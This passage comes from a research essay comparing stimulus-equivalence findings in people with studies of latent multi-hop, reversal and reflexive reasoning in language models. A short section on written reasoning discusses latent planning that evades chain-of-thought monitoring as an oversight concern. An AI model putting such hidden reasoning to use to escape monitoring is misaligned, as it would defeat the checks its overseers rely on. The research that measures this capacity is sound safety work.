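A third experiment avoids that problem. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B new facts linking fictional people to real things, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala. They then asked about the real thing without naming it, for example when Nadia's favorite programming language first came out. Because Nadia is fictional, no text could have paired her with that year. The model knew more than 99 percent of the new facts and about 65 percent of the real ones, and it answered about 20 percent of the two-hop questions without writing out any reasoning first. If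 it had combined the facts whenever it knew both, it would have scored about 64 percent, so it combined them roughly a third of the time.

So models can join separately learned facts internally, but two newly taught facts didn't join at all.

### Training on composed facts

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, asked whether a model would learn to combine facts if its original training text contained combined ones. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes, such as a birthday and a university, plus one friend and one enemy. Some models were also trained on composed sentences, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford", for only half of the people. People in the other half had friends and enemies only within that half, so none of them appeared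 in a composed sentence, even as the unnamed friend or enemy.

Karmim and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on questions about three quarters of the exposed people and tested them on the remaining quarter and on the unexposed half. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without written steps:

| Composed text in training | Two-hop, exposed people | Single facts, unexposed people | Two-hop, unexposed people |
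|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 97 | 1 |
| Sentences that name the friend | 2 | 89 | 2 |
| Sentences that don't name the friend | 54 | 75 | 1 |
| Both kinds, in sentences and as structured data | 76 | 82 | 1 |

In the first row, the model knew nearly all the single facts but could join almost none of them. Models with up to 774 million weights did no better. Composed text helped only with the exposed people.

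The composed text took up most of the training, and in some conditions the models forgot many single facts about unexposed people. A behavior analyst might object that these models hadn't mastered the baseline, but the objection doesn't hold for a second architecture, similar to Llama. With one kind of composed text, it recalled 99 percent of the single facts about unexposed people but correctly answered only 1 percent of the two-hop questions about them. Its best two-hop score for exposed people was 78 percent.

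Those high scores may not reflect joining either. The composed sentences covered the exposed people in both the test and the fine-tuning questions, so the model had probably already read many of the answers. In the best GPT-2 condition, it named a person's friend or enemy correctly only 60 percent of the time, yet it answered 76 percent of the questions that depend on knowing one of them. It could hardly do so if it first had to work out who the friend or enemy was. Sentences that name the friend barely helped, which is also consistent with the model not joining facts, because in "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford" it can predict Ashford from Delia Crane alone.

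Karmim and colleagues suspect that the training created associations for particular people rather than a reusable way of joining facts. If so, the experimenters had in effect trained the A-to-C relation directly, and the model derived little. Their title describes a limit on composition, but the experiment gives little evidence of composition in either group.

### From the prompt and from memory

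In *ImplicitHop* (2026), Detkov, Karish and colleagues compared facts in the prompt with facts in the weights. They built chains of one to six real facts from Wikidata, a public database. Finding the birth year of the director of "Jaws", for example, takes two hops. They tested three large open models, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, with reasoning turned off.

Detkov and colleagues limited the memory test to chains in which the model had answered each single-fact question correctly. For the prompt test, they stated the facts with invented names and mixed in sixteen decoy chains that used the same relations.

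| Hops | Facts in the prompt | Facts in memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 37–64% |
| 3 | at least 94% | not above the two-hop range |
| 4 | 81% for Kimi | at most 12% |
| 6 | 29% for Kimi, chance for the other two | 2–6% |

Accuracy at six hops rose to between 36 and 71 percent when Detkov and colleagues stated the facts in the prompt under their real names, so that the models could use both sources.

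When models answer from memory, accuracy falls steeply as chains get longer. A two-hop chain has one join and a four-hop chain has three. If the best model had an independent 64 percent chance of succeeding at each join, it would answer about 26 percent of four-hop questions correctly, but no model exceeded 12 percent.

Even the two-hop scores may overstate how well models join two facts. Detkov and colleagues removed chains in which Wikidata directly linked entities that weren't next to each other in the chain, but a model's training text may still have mentioned a film and its director's birth year on the same page. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, excluded questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training text. The best models they tested got 80 percent right when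 the unnamed link was a country but only 5 percent when it was a year, as in a question about who hosted the Olympics in the year an actress was born. A single two-hop score can therefore depend mostly on which relations the experimenter chose.

Language models can fail two-hop questions even when the prompt contains the necessary facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which the prompt gives three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, then asks about one of those people. Transformers with eight billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first.

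Detkov and colleagues' other benchmark was also much harder than their chains. They listed the links in a random network of 50 to 60 nodes and asked 15 models to name a node exactly two links from a given one. The three main models scored 99 to 100 percent when asked for a direct neighbor, but only 9 to 40 percent at two links. About one node in seven is at that distance in such a network, so the lowest score is no better than picking a node at random. A chain has only one next step, whereas each node here has about three neighbors, and the model also has to exclude nodes it could reach directly. The equivalence tests most often given to people are closer to the chains.

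These percentages are for particular models, and frontier models have been improving quickly at answering without written steps. GPT-6 Astra, for example, does much better on such questions than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

### Why the second step fails

A transformer passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which works on the results of the one below. To answer where Zid's tutor was born without writing out intermediate steps, it has to identify the tutor, Cug, in one layer and then retrieve Cug's birthplace, Vek, in a later layer. The fact about Cug's birthplace therefore has to be available in that later layer.

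Ordinary training does little to make a model store the second fact of a two-hop question in its later layers. When a training sentence says "Cug was born in Vek", the input names Cug, so the model can look up the birthplace in its early layers. A two-hop question doesn't name Cug, so the model identifies Cug only partway through its layers, perhaps after those that store the birthplace. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this problem "depth-local storage" in *DiscoLoop*.

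The order in which the two facts are stored across layers can't fully explain why models fail two-hop questions without written steps. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, the two would be in the right order about half the time, and models would score around 50 percent. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training only the lower layers on the first facts and only higher layers on the second, but two-hop accuracy without written steps didn't improve.

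Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found out more by controlling which facts a model had practiced joining. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 facts about 2,000 invented entities, each with its own token. They also trained it on two-hop questions, but built those questions from only 95 percent of the facts. The other 5 percent appeared only as single facts. The test used new combinations of both kinds:

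| First fact practiced in two-hop questions | Second fact practiced in two-hop questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect in the end |
| No | Yes | Clear improvement, later in training |
| Yes | No | Near chance |
| No | No | Near chance |

The result depended on the second fact. Zhang and colleagues traced the difference to the upper layers. For a single fact, the model has worked out the answer by about the fifth layer, and the layers above only convert it into an output. These upper layers learn to use an unnamed middle term as a cue only for facts where two-hop training required it.

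This pattern explains the earlier results. Nadia's taste in programming languages was new to Llama, but facts about Scala had probably served as second steps somewhere in its original training, while Russ and Hay's second facts had not. The unexposed people in Karmim and colleagues' experiment lacked practice on both facts, so the experiment couldn't show that only practice on the second fact was needed.

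One remedy is to run the same layers twice, so that the model can look up on the second pass any fact it could look up on the first. With this change, Zhang and colleagues' model correctly answered 97 percent of questions with an unpracticed second fact and 84 percent of those with two unpracticed facts. Fu and colleagues set a harder test by adding a separate group of 500 entities about which the model learned only single facts. Their looped model correctly answered 71.1 percent of questions about the practiced group and 8.3 percent of those about the separate group.

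The looped model had nearly always found the middle term by the end of the first pass, but it represented the term very differently as an answer than as an input. When Fu and colleagues mixed the input representation back into the model between passes, without further training, accuracy approached 100 percent for both groups. Balesni and colleagues had guessed that the problem was the middle term's dual role as answer and input, and Wang and Sun proposed a similar explanation for the reversal curse.

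Changing the training text can also work. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) trained an ordinary transformer without loops and repeated each fact in a second format. This format used a placeholder token to shift the fact so that its relation took the position of the second relation in a two-hop question. The model eventually combined facts that had never appeared in its two-hop training questions. Without the second format, its accuracy on these combinations stayed near zero.

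Venuto and Venuto then removed parts of the training to see which were necessary. The model failed if only the unpracticed facts appeared in the new format, and it failed on all facts if training included no two-hop questions. Identity statements, another proposed remedy, didn't replace those questions here. The learner apparently needs both practice at joining some facts and a shared format that connects the rest to them, whereas relational frame theory requires only the practice. It is unclear why the placeholder works. It changes a fact's position in the sequence, but the cue still enters at the first layer, so depth-local storage doesn't obviously predict the improvement. They offer their explanation as a hypothesis and tested it only on small models with invented symbols.

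### Right answers without the middle term

In large models trained on ordinary text, the steps don't always come in order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3 8B and an older model, GPT-J, on questions of two to four hops from an existing set for testing edited models. They copied the model's internal state at each layer into another prompt to see which entities it could name from that state. In Llama, the final answer to a four-hop question became readable at about layer 4 on average, and the first middle term between layers 5 and 6. But in two-hop questions, the middle term became readable first. The questions were about real people and places, so the model may have associated some subjects directly with the final answers.

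In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) found signs of such direct answers even on two-step questions. When a small Llama model gave the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, they could read the English opposite from its middle layers, but when it gave the birth year of a film's director, they usually couldn't identify the director there. The method can miss information that a model stores in another form, but a second method gave similar results.

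A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the model combined two facts, just as the lookup table's perfect transitivity scores didn't show that the table had derived anything.

### What written reasoning changes

Once a model has written "Zid's tutor is Cug", the name Cug is part of its input. The name enters at the first layer, in the form the model learned to use as a cue, so the second step becomes an ordinary single-fact question. Writing out the first step avoids both the storage problem and the mismatch between the two codes, but it can't supply a fact the model doesn't know.

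Khandelwal and Pavlick measured how often models got a two-step question wrong after getting each step right separately. This failure rate was 49 percent for GPT-4o and 41 percent for DeepSeek-V3, which answer at once, and 18 percent for o4-mini and 31 percent for DeepSeek-R1, which are reasoning models of the same generation. Some of the reasoning models' remaining failures may come from the prompts, which gave ten examples of inputs and outputs without stating the task. Because the models also differ in other ways, the comparison isolates the effect of writing out the reasoning less cleanly than Balesni and colleagues' experiment, in which one model could go from chance to high accuracy on the same questions.

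A two-hop score means little unless the evaluator states whether the model could write out its reasoning before answering. Asking for a short answer doesn't prevent this, since many current models reason in text that the user doesn't see. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes blocking such text for 14 models on 43 benchmarks, using specific prompts and limits on output format. ("No-CoT" means without chain of thought, or written reasoning.) GPT-5.5 still answered about half of the questions that take a person roughly three minutes.

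Which condition to test depends on the purpose of the test. The developer of the drug chatbot should test it with the reasoning setting that users will get. Balesni and colleagues were interested in oversight, so the score without written reasoning was the important one for them, because people can check a model's reasoning only if the model needs to write it down. They concluded that two-hop questions are a poor guide to whether a model could plan something harmful without writing it down.

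### Distance, structure and delay in people

In behavior analysis, a node is a stimulus that links two others. If people are trained on AB, BC, CD and DE, one node (B) separates A from C, and three (B, C and D) separate A from E. In many experiments, adults match pairs separated by fewer nodes faster and more accurately, at least in the first rounds of testing. Sidman doubted that distance itself was the cause, because the members of an equivalence class should be interchangeable. Some experiments that gave every baseline relation equal practice found no reliable effect of distance.

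Imperfect learning could explain part of the decline, since errors on the trained pairings accumulate over a longer chain. This explanation is less likely for Detkov and colleagues' models, which had answered all the single-fact questions correctly.

Russin and colleagues found that distance has the opposite effect in a ranking that people know by heart. Distant items differ more in rank, while members of a group have no ranks to compare. *AutoHebb* (Levine, van Dijk and Kay, 2026) gives neural networks separate tests, one on which of two items ranks higher and one on whether two items belong to the same group. A score on "if A is more than B and B is more than C" is therefore weak evidence of how distance affects equivalence.

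People and language models should differ most in how training structure affects them. Adults tend to form classes less often after a linear series than after one-to-many or many-to-one training. A language model that learns the pairings in its weights should do best after a linear series, because the A-to-C test then requires no reversal. An experimenter who used the best structure for people might conclude that a model can't combine relations when it can combine them but can't reverse them.

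Some people also fail the first round of testing and pass a later one, although nobody has told them which answers were right. Behavior analysts call this delayed emergence, and Sidman's later pupils showed it. The test itself may help, because each trial shows the person new combinations of stimuli and gives another chance to find choices that fit together. Asking a language model the same question again in a new conversation can't help in this way, since its weights haven't changed and it has no record of the first attempt. Leaving earlier test trials in the prompt would be a closer comparison.

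Networks show a different kind of delay, in which improvement comes from more training rather than more testing. Zhang and colleagues' model answered its training questions almost perfectly long before it could answer new combinations of practiced facts, so an experimenter who stopped early would have recorded a failure. No amount of extra training helped when the model had never practiced combining the second fact with another.

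## Reflexivity, and whether the three properties come together

The symmetry and transitivity results so far mostly come from different models that had learned different facts, so they don't show whether any one language model, after one round of training, treats a set of items as a class. To show that, the same model has to pass the tests for reflexivity, symmetry and transitivity together.

Of the three properties, only reflexivity follows from the other two. Symmetry doesn't, because "at least as tall as" is reflexive and transitive but not symmetric. Transitivity doesn't either. "Lives within a mile of" is reflexive and symmetric, but if Ann lives within a mile of Ben, and Ben within a mile of Cal, Ann and Cal may live nearly two miles apart. Reflexivity does follow, because if A goes with B, then B goes with A by symmetry, and so A goes with A by transitivity. A perfectly logical learner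 with symmetry and transitivity would therefore have reflexivity too. Experimenters still test it because a learner can pass the symmetry and transitivity tests without using logic, for example by elimination.

### Matching a thing to itself

The reflexivity test is also the easiest to pass for an irrelevant reason. Kent could match printed words to identical printed words before he could read them, because they looked alike. A learner that can do this will match A1 to A1 with or without training, so passing doesn't show that it has put A1 in a class with B1.

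Pretrained language models can do something similar by copying. When asked which of ZID, CUG and VEK goes with ZID, a model can pick the string that appears twice. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) asked saved versions of the open model OLMo 2 to repeat a token, and concluded that models acquire this ability during pretraining. Carrillo and colleagues trained their small networks from scratch, and the lack of pretraining may be one reason most of those networks failed on reflexivity.

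A more informative test covers several relations. A model that accepts any statement in which a word repeats will correctly accept "ZID equals ZID" but also wrongly accept "ZID is less than ZID."

### New tokens, familiar relations

In *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) ran tests of this kind on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They added new tokens to each model's vocabulary and gave each token a random embedding, which is the list of about four thousand numbers that represents a token in these models. During training, they adjusted only these new embeddings.

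This has two advantages over fine-tuning on nonsense syllables. No part of a new token appeared in the model's original training, and the model's handling of "equal to" must come from that training, since nothing in the model has changed except the new tokens.

The training used yes-or-no questions about three relations: equality, "less than", and "proper subset" (one set lies inside another without being identical to it). Some questions were worded negatively ("Is it wrong that...?"), which reverses the correct answer. The models had to answer without written reasoning. Shaki and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times with different random embeddings and averaged the scores.

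For equality, the minimal training set had two chains of tokens. It stated that v1 equals v2, v2 equals v3 and so on, did the same for the u tokens, and added that one v token does not equal one u token. The enriched sets directly taught properties other than the one being tested. Shaki and colleagues compared the scores with guessing and with a baseline, the score of a model that ignores the question and accepts statements as often as they were true in training. These are Llama's results for equality:

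| Test | Minimal set | Baseline | Enriched set | Baseline | Premises in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Symmetry | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.62–0.72 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Transitivity, two links | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Transitivity, three links | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Transitivity, four links | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

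Llama's minimal reflexivity score is high but slightly below the baseline. Two chains of five tokens make eight true statements and one false one, so a model that accepted eight statements in nine would score 0.89 on a test where every statement is true.

The enriched score of 0.98 is much better evidence. Its baseline of 0.44 is what we would expect if the training covered all 90 ordered pairs of different tokens, 40 of them equal and 50 unequal. A general tendency to agree can't explain near-perfect reflexivity after such training, but detecting that a token appears twice could.

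The enriched scores come from separate rounds of training, so they can't show whether the three properties emerge together. Before the reflexivity test, for instance, the model had already been trained directly on symmetry and transitivity. Only the minimal set resembles Sidman and Tailby's design, with one round of training followed by every test, and Llama scored below 90 percent on all of those tests.

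Separate averages would not show whether the three properties occur together, even if the averages were higher. A model that passed each of the three tests for 75 percent of its classes might have passed all three for as many as 75 percent of the classes or as few as 25 percent. An experimenter has to count the classes for which the model passed all three tests, as Barnes and colleagues did when they required a good score on every pairing from each participant.

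The last column shows that Llama did no better across two or more links when the premises were in the prompt, so its difficulty with transitivity wasn't specific to facts learned in training. Llama is a small model by current standards, and stronger ones might do better in both conditions. Mistral's results were more uneven, with scores after enriched training of 0.94 on reflexivity, 0.40 to 0.49 on symmetry, and about 0.5 on transitivity.

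### A habit of agreeing

Llama's best transitivity scores were for "less than". The minimal training set for this relation put ten tokens in order and contained only nine statements, all true, that one token was less than the next.

| Statement | Correct judgment | Accuracy | How often Llama accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 < v3, v1 < v4 and so on | true | 0.97–0.99 | 97–99% |
| v2 < v1 | false | 0.01 | 99% |
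| v1 < v1 | false | 0.09 | 91% |

Llama accepted almost everything, including that v2 is less than v1 right after learning the opposite order. Shaki and colleagues acknowledge that a model can succeed on these unbalanced tests by always giving the same answer. Because of the negative questions, Llama's habit is better described as treating every statement about the new tokens as true than as saying "yes". This habit isn't surprising, because every training statement was true and only the embeddings could change, so embeddings that made the model agree with anything would have fit the data perfectly.

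The same table casts more doubt on reflexivity. After minimal training, Llama accepted that a token equals itself 86 percent of the time and that a token is less than itself 91 percent of the time. After enriched training, the figures were 98 and 42 percent, so it distinguished the two relations, but not reliably.

Adding false statements to the transitivity test made it harder for Llama to pass by agreeing with every statement. Its accuracy fell to between 0.55 and 0.65 for tokens two to six places apart, but was 0.90 for tokens eight or nine places apart. In a row of ten, any pair that far apart includes the first or last token, so Llama may have relied on the end items, as Geerts and colleagues' small transformer did.

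The study's text is more positive than its tables. It reports that after enriched training, Llama succeeded on every property of every relation, apart from an exception involving the proper subset. But in the tables, transitivity of equality is inconclusive across three and four links, and asymmetry, the rule that if v1 is less than v2 then v2 isn't less than v1, is inconclusive at seven of nine distances. For neighboring tokens, Llama's accuracy on asymmetry was 0.12, so it still accepted the wrong order 88 percent of the time. The published version, *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), is more careful, describing the models as mostly better than chance but not consistent on every question.

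Shaki and colleagues' further conclusion, that the reversal curse is a linguistic problem caused by the ambiguity of "is", doesn't follow from the symmetry scores, because their test differs from the reversal test in a more important way. In "Is v1 equal to v2?", both tokens are part of the input and the answer is yes or no. Each training step can therefore adjust both embeddings, and the model never has to produce either token. The models that Berglund and colleagues trained had to produce a name that had appeared in their training only as a cue.

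The symmetry score of 0.75 is also based on little evidence. A baseline of 0.50 implies that true and false statements were weighted equally, and the minimal set contained only one inequality to reverse. Half of the score therefore seems to depend on a single pair of tokens.

### Classes in the embeddings

If a model has formed a class, the embeddings of the class's members might become more alike. To check for this, Shaki and colleagues reduced the embeddings to the two dimensions along which they varied most. After enriched training on equality, the v and u tokens formed two separate clusters. After training on "less than", the tokens lay along a curve in the right order, much as Llama's embeddings for ordinary numbers do.

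The clusters are weaker evidence of derived relations. They appeared in a condition where Shaki and colleagues had already taught the model symmetry and transitivity, so the training itself indicated which tokens belonged together. They also appeared only when Shaki and colleagues averaged the embeddings from all ten runs.

When Shaki and colleagues put the averaged embeddings back into Llama, it scored 1.00 on reflexivity, 0.79 to 0.89 on symmetry, and 0.49 to 0.51 on transitivity, each after training in the other properties. If learning about neighbors had been enough to link a whole chain, Llama should have recognized that v1 equals v3, but its transitivity scores were no better than guessing.

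Shaki and colleagues suggest in the published version that the main reasoning happens during training, not when the model answers. This would make sense if the model had formed a cluster, because training would have moved v1 and v3 close together and the model could compare them directly, without using v2. The reading list *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* allows for the same possibility when a model finds a compact way to store many examples. (Out-of-context reasoning means drawing a conclusion from facts that the model learned in training and that aren't in the prompt.) But the chance-level transitivity scores suggest that, at least for equality, training on neighbors didn't move v1 and v3 close together.

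### How teaching reflexivity could produce symmetry

Reflexivity does not logically imply symmetry, but training a network on reflexive statements can still affect whether it learns symmetry, because what it learns about one pairing can change how it stores another. An identity bridge is a set of training statements that link each item to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". Lin, Chen and Xu introduced it to help with two-hop questions. Ma and colleagues then used it against the reversal curse and proved that it works in a one-layer transformer. The proof is easiest to follow with two married couples, Alice and Bob, and Carol and Dan.

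The model receives a person and a relation, such as "Alice" and "husband". It has a table with one column for each possible input, and the column gives a score to every possible answer. The model adds the person's column to the relation's column, and the name with the highest total becomes the most probable answer. (Ma and colleagues fix the attention so that both inputs count equally.)

Suppose the training facts are that Alice's husband is Bob and Carol's husband is Dan. Many different tables would give the right answers. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025) shows that, if training goes on long enough, this kind of model tends toward the table with the smallest nuclear norm among those in which each right answer wins by at least one point. The nuclear norm is a measure of a table's size that is smaller when the columns resemble each other than when similarly large numbers form unrelated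 patterns.

Without identity statements, Bob is never an input, as in the proof that Jeon and colleagues review. The simplest table therefore leaves his column at zero, and the model can only choose at random between Alice and Carol as his wife.

"The name of Bob is Bob" changes this, because Bob's column now has to put Bob ahead of everyone else. It still doesn't have to put Alice ahead of Carol. Whether it does depends on four differences:

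- f is how far Alice's column puts Alice ahead of Carol.
- l is how far Alice's column puts Bob ahead of Dan.
- m is how far Bob's column puts Bob ahead of Dan.
- g is how far Bob's column puts Alice ahead of Carol.

The part of the nuclear norm that comes from these differences is

√(f² + g² + l² + m² + 2|fm − gl|)

The fact about Alice's husband requires l to be at least 1. Without identity statements, the table that minimizes the formula has f and m at zero, so the formula reduces to 1 + |g|. This is smallest when g is also zero, which produces the reversal curse.

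Identity statements also require f and m to be at least 1. If f, l and m are all 1, the norm is √5, or about 2.24, when g is zero, but only 2 when g is 1, so storing the reverse now gives a smaller norm than leaving it out. When g is 1, Alice's column and Bob's column favor the same couple in the same way, which is close to what a behavior analyst would call a class. These figures leave out the part of the norm that concerns the choice between women and men. Ma and colleagues prove that g stays above zero when that part is included, though it need not be exactly 1.

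The model also has to answer with a woman's name. Here is one table that fits all the training statements, with the totals for two questions on the right:

| Answer | Alice | Bob | "husband" | "wife" | Alice's husband | Bob's wife |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| Carol | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | **1** | 0 |
| Dan | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

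No training statement in the proof contains the word "wife". Ma and colleagues assume that the embedding for "wife" is the opposite of the one for "husband", so its column has the same numbers with the signs reversed. If the "wife" column were all zeros instead, Bob's column would determine the answer, and the model would reply that Bob's wife is Bob. They also set the embedding for "name" to zero. That matters less for the choice of wife, because a column for "name" would add the same amount to Alice as to Carol.

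The identity statements separate Alice from Carol, and the assumption about "wife" separates the women from the men. Ma and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that relations often correspond to directions among word embeddings. Treating "husband" and "wife" as exact opposites is still a strong idealization, since the words share most of their meaning. A matching-to-sample test wouldn't need them to be exact opposites, because if Bob is the sample and the only choices are Alice and Carol, any g above zero is enough.

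### Which statements produced the 50 percent

Ma and colleagues confirmed the proof's prediction in a one-layer transformer with ten pairs, then tested identity statements on a pretrained Llama model with one billion weights. They invented 100 couples by pairing real names at random, and did the same for parents and children. When trained on the one-way facts alone, the model scored zero on the reversed questions. The best version of the identity bridge raised accuracy to about 50 percent for both relations.

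That version did not use "The name of Alice is Alice". Its training statements were:

- The name of Alice's husband is Bob (repeated six times).
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

When Ma and colleagues used the simpler statement about Alice's name, the model never learned to reverse the facts. It answered about 60 percent of the questions by repeating the name it had been given, for example answering "Bob" when asked who Bob's wife was. The one-layer model would make the same mistake if "wife" had no effect.

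This is a problem for using the proof to explain the larger model. The theorem covers the simple statements, and Ma and colleagues show that the two versions are equivalent in the one-layer model, but only one of them worked in the pretrained model. A possible reason is that a pretrained model can already answer "The name of Alice is?" correctly by copying, without changing how it stores Alice.

Training on "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" could reveal the reverse relation. The sentence is nearly a tautology and doesn't mention Bob, but anyone who knows that Alice's husband is Bob can substitute his name and get "The wife of Bob is Alice", which is the tested fact. The model gets practice in going from Bob to Alice if it works out who the husband is as it reads, but not if it only copies the name from the question.

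The model seems to have started by copying. Within a few training steps, it named Bob as his own wife almost every time. This error fell to about 10 percent within the first 200 steps, then slowly became more common again. Correct reversals increased more slowly, and the two answers competed for the rest of training.

No training statement gave Bob's name and asked for Alice's, so the 50 percent result counts as a derived relation, but it doesn't test symmetry alone. The model learned to link "Alice's husband" both to the name Bob and to the wife Alice, and then had to get from Bob to Alice. This resembles one-to-many training, where the untaught link requires both symmetry and transitivity. The model was also trained to answer questions about wives, which training only on one-way facts about husbands would not include.

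The practical benefit is small, because a developer who can write "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" could just as easily write "Bob's wife is Alice". The result matters more as evidence that next-token training can teach models to reverse some facts that the training text states in only one order.

How many they learn depends on details that have little to do with the relation. When Ma and colleagues replaced the names with single-token numbers, accuracy came close to 100 percent. With three-token names such as "Catalina", it was 10 percent. Accuracy also varied with weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights during training. It was 12 percent with weight decay set to 0.15, 55 percent at 0.30 and 33 percent at 0.45. The theory predicts some benefit from weight decay, which also favors a small nuclear norm, but it doesn't predict which setting will work best.

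### From reflexivity to transitivity

Identity statements can also help a model infer C from A. Lin, Chen and Xu trained small transformers from scratch on separate A-to-B and B-to-C facts, with no two-hop (A-to-C) questions. The models failed to combine the facts until the training also linked each B to itself. With that addition and only one kind of A-to-B relation, they answered nearly all the two-hop questions. Four designs, based on GPT-2, Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma, gave the same result.

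Without identity statements, the models did not treat B as the same item when it was an answer and when it was a cue, the problem Balesni and colleagues had suspected. Lin, Chen and Xu showed this by taking a model's internal activity after it had worked out B from A and inserting it where B would normally appear in a B-to-C question. The model could not produce C from this activity.

Lin, Chen and Xu argue that with identity statements, the model learns a direct link from A to C, which they call a shortcut, instead of going from A to B and then from B to C. They prove that in a one-layer version, the same preference for a small nuclear norm creates this link during training. The larger networks behaved much like the one-layer version.

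A direct link works well as long as each A leads to only one C. Suppose Zid's tutor, neighbor and doctor were all born in different towns. Zid would then have a link to each town, but the links wouldn't show which town was the tutor's. Accuracy did fall steadily as Lin, Chen and Xu increased the number of A-to-B relations from one to nine. Weight decay or smaller starting weights restored much of the lost accuracy. These changes also moved the model's internal state for "Zid's tutor" closer to its state for the tutor's name, as expected if the model identifies the tutor as an intermediate step.

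The shortcut works best when there is one unnamed relation and each A leads to one C within its class, as in an ordinary equivalence test. A model could therefore pass the transitivity test and still do badly on facts that involve many relations. Venuto and Venuto found that identity statements couldn't replace practice on two-hop questions, which is another reason not to expect the same success everywhere.

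Pretrained models also showed signs of direct links. Lin, Chen and Xu fine-tuned several on single facts and then gave them prompts that left out the middle step, such as "the novel was born in the city of", which omits the author. When a model had learned to answer the corresponding two-hop question, the author's birthplace had usually become a more probable answer to the incomplete prompt.

Identity statements also helped only with the items they covered. When Lin, Chen and Xu removed or corrupted some of the statements, two-hop accuracy roughly matched the proportion left intact. Models given intact statements for 80 percent of the items evidently didn't learn that everything goes with itself and apply this to the other 20 percent. Relational frame theory predicts that kind of generalization after enough examples, and a child who can match letters to themselves doesn't need a separate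 lesson for each new letter.

Direct links can also produce false conclusions. *Generalization or Hallucination?* reports that in five language models, the same tendency to associate concepts led to correct inferences when the concepts were causally related and to invented facts when they weren't. If identity statements improve symmetry or transitivity, experimenters should therefore check whether the model has also begun to connect unrelated items.

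## Transformation of function and out-of-context reasoning

The tests described so far show which items a learner connects, but not how it will act on those connections. The model in the brand-name drug example might correctly answer every question about which drug is which and still fail to warn a user who mentions having a beer with the pills.

Behavior analysts test this next step by training a person to respond a certain way to one member of a class and then presenting the other members. If the person responds to those the same way, they call it transfer of function. Relational frame theory's broader term, transformation of function, also covers responses that change to fit the relation, as when a person responds more strongly to a stimulus that is "more than" the trained one.

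AI researchers have separately developed a similar test for one form of out-of-context reasoning. They train a model on descriptions of a behavior and check whether it starts to behave that way.

### Shocks and rankings

In *The transfer of respondent eliciting and extinction functions through stimulus equivalence classes*, Dougher, Augustson and colleagues (1994) used matching-to-sample to teach eight people two classes of four stimuli. They then paired one member of the first class with an electric shock and showed one member of the second class without a shock. They presented the remaining stimuli and measured skin conductance, which rises with fear. In six of the eight people, the reaction transferred to members of the first class that had never been paired with a shock. The second class served as a control, since a nervous person might react to every stimulus.

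Dougher, Hamilton and colleagues (2007) tested transformation of function in *Transformation of the discriminative and eliciting functions of generalized relational stimuli*. They taught students to choose the smallest of three shapes when they saw symbol A, the middle one for B and the largest for C, then paired B with a mild shock. Six of eight students reacted less to A than to B, and more to C than to B. These six therefore reacted most strongly to C, which had never been paired with a shock. Transfer alone can't explain this, because it would make C at most as alarming as B. If the order of the three reactions were random, at least six of eight students would show this pattern in about one of every 2,300 experiments.

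Munnelly, Stewart and Dymond (2019), in *Symbolic Generalization of Discriminative Functions*, point out that the students in that study had repeatedly picked large shapes when they saw C, so C may have come to stand for "large" by simple association. To avoid this, they used pictures of different quantities to teach people a "more than" cue and a "less than" cue, then used only those cues to rank five abstract images from A to E. Participants next learned to press a bar at a low, steady rate for C, the middle image. If the ranking transformed this response, they should press more slowly for A and B and faster for D and E.

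Half of the participants did so in the first experiment. None did in the second, which always showed the images in order from A to E. Three out of four did in the third, which repeated the test. The effect can therefore appear without the direct association with size, but small changes in procedure can hide it.

When stimuli are related as opposites, the response itself can change. Johansson describes a study by Roche and colleagues in which people learned to respond to certain stimuli with actions such as waving and clapping. Cues for "same" and "opposite" then influenced how they responded to related stimuli.

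*Extinction of transferred avoidance functions* cites Fields and colleagues, who consider transfer of function a more reliable sign of relatedness than matching, because people can pass a matching test even if some members of a class are more closely related than others. A weak link may be enough to pick the right comparison when the wrong ones have no link. But the bar-pressing results show that a test of function can miss a relation that people have learned.

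### From description to behavior

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. One chatbot, Pangolin, answers in German, and another, Aardvark, responds to the name of a country with that country's calling code. The training text included no examples of these seven chatbots' responses. The test prompt named a chatbot and asked it a question. To pass, the model had to answer as that chatbot would, without writing out any reasoning.

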